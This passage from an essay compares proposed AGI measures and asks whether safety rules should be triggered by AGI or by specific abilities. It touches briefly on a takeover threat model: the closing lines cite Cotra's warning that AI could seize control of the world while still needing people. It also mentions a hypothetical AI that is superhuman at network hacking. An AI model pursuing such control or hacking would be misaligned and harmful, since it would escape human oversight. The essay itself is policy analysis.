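Here $z_i$ is the system's score on ability $i$, and $\bar{z}$ is its average score over all $N$ abilities. A system that is equally far above people at every ability has a $J$ of 0. On the mathematics and visual-puzzle tests, $J$ fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro.

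To stop extreme scores from dominating, they suggest capping scores, for example at three standard deviations. This is reasonable for describing a product to its users but bad for spotting a dangerous peak. A system 30 standard deviations above people at mathematics and exactly average at visual puzzles would get capped scores of 3 and 0, and therefore a $J$ of 1.5, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They acknowledge that the cap is somewhat arbitrary, and say that a large change in $J$ from one model to the next may be an early warning of safety problems.

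*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiling AI systems on ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Each system would do the same tasks as a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, and its score on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it beats. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

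Comparing AI with a sample of ordinary adults on each of the ten faculties should be a good way to tell when AI's last weakness disappears. It would be a poor way to measure how far AI's strengths extend, because the highest possible score is beating 100% of the sample, which is unlikely to include a Fields medalist. The ten faculties also leave out speed, which Burnell and colleagues want researchers to measure separately. Good tests are scarcest for faculties including learning, metacognition and social cognition, where AI's remaining gaps may be.

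Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, defines AGI by time instead. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time $t$ for each. A one-minute AGI might answer questions better than experts who have a minute to reply, while a one-year AGI would have to outdo them at projects like writing a book. Forecasters can then give a date for each value of $t$ instead of a single date for AGI. This is the most useful of these measures if task length is what limits AI. But by 2026 AI could do some week-long tasks and still failed at some that take minutes, so it may not reach these milestones in order either. Forecasters must also still decide which cognitive tasks to count.

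Toner would stop trying to measure AGI and instead name the event that matters. She thinks people mostly use the term in two ways. Some mean that AI will get much better than it is now. They can say that directly, or say "superintelligence", which is still distant enough to indicate a rough direction. Others expect a particular change, and she thinks they should state what would cause it. For example, fully automated AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people might cause massive, permanent job losses. These events could happen at different times and in either order. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of the right event beforehand. A reader also doubted that "superintelligence" would stay useful, since people were already stretching its meaning.

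In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone. AI systems would reach it if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres, and eventually they would need new science. Early in 2026 she thought AI might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She likes the milestone because people who say AGI is already here would often find that forecast crazy, so it exposes a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides.

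The measures lead to very different assessments of the AI in the earlier example, which is decisively superhuman at breaking into networks in 2028 but doesn't reach human level on everything until 2032.

| Measure | What it would show in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | The top rating in the narrow column, as for a chess program |
| Jaggedness profile | A tall peak, if hacking is on the list, but capped |
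| Ten faculties | Possibly nothing unusual, since hacking isn't a faculty |
| t-AGI | A low $t$, if the AI is still weak at most long tasks |
| Toner's named events | An alarm, if someone had named this one |
| Self-sufficient AI | Nothing yet, and perhaps nothing in 2032 |

### Policies that wait for AGI

Suppose a government decides to require strict security and outside testing once AGI exists. If AGI is forecast for 2032 but the ability the rules were meant to deal with arrives in 2028, the rules would take effect four years late. Making the AGI forecast more accurate wouldn't help, because the rules would be late even if the 2032 forecast were exactly right.

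Rules tied to particular abilities would start sooner, but they could still start too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that specific abilities can appear suddenly even while overall performance improves steadily. For instance, models got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. If sudden jumps are common, a rule has to apply well before the dangerous level, because an AI might test far below that level one month and above it the next.

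The best argument for keeping AGI as the trigger is that it is one milestone, and everyone has heard of it. Governments and companies that have to act together need something simple to agree on. Ten separate thresholds mean ten tests to negotiate, and ten chances to argue that a result doesn't count. They also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

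$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

After a few of those, people may stop taking the alarms seriously. Toner grants that a vague shared term was useful while AI was far from meeting any definition of it, because everyone using the term at least had the same general direction in mind.

But a shared trigger only coordinates people if they can agree that it has happened, and they already disagree about whether AGI exists. If a treaty took effect "at AGI", some signatories would now consider it in force, while others would think that was still a long way off. The Forecasting Research Institute's method could avoid this dispute, since a vote by a fixed panel gives a clear answer. Judging by the panel's own forecast of 2050, though, that answer would probably come late.

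Self-sufficient AI might work better as a single milestone, because people can picture it and would find it harder to argue about. For a while, though, nobody would be sure whether the few remaining human jobs were essential. Cotra herself warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place, because AI could plausibly take control of the world while it still needed people to maintain the power stations.
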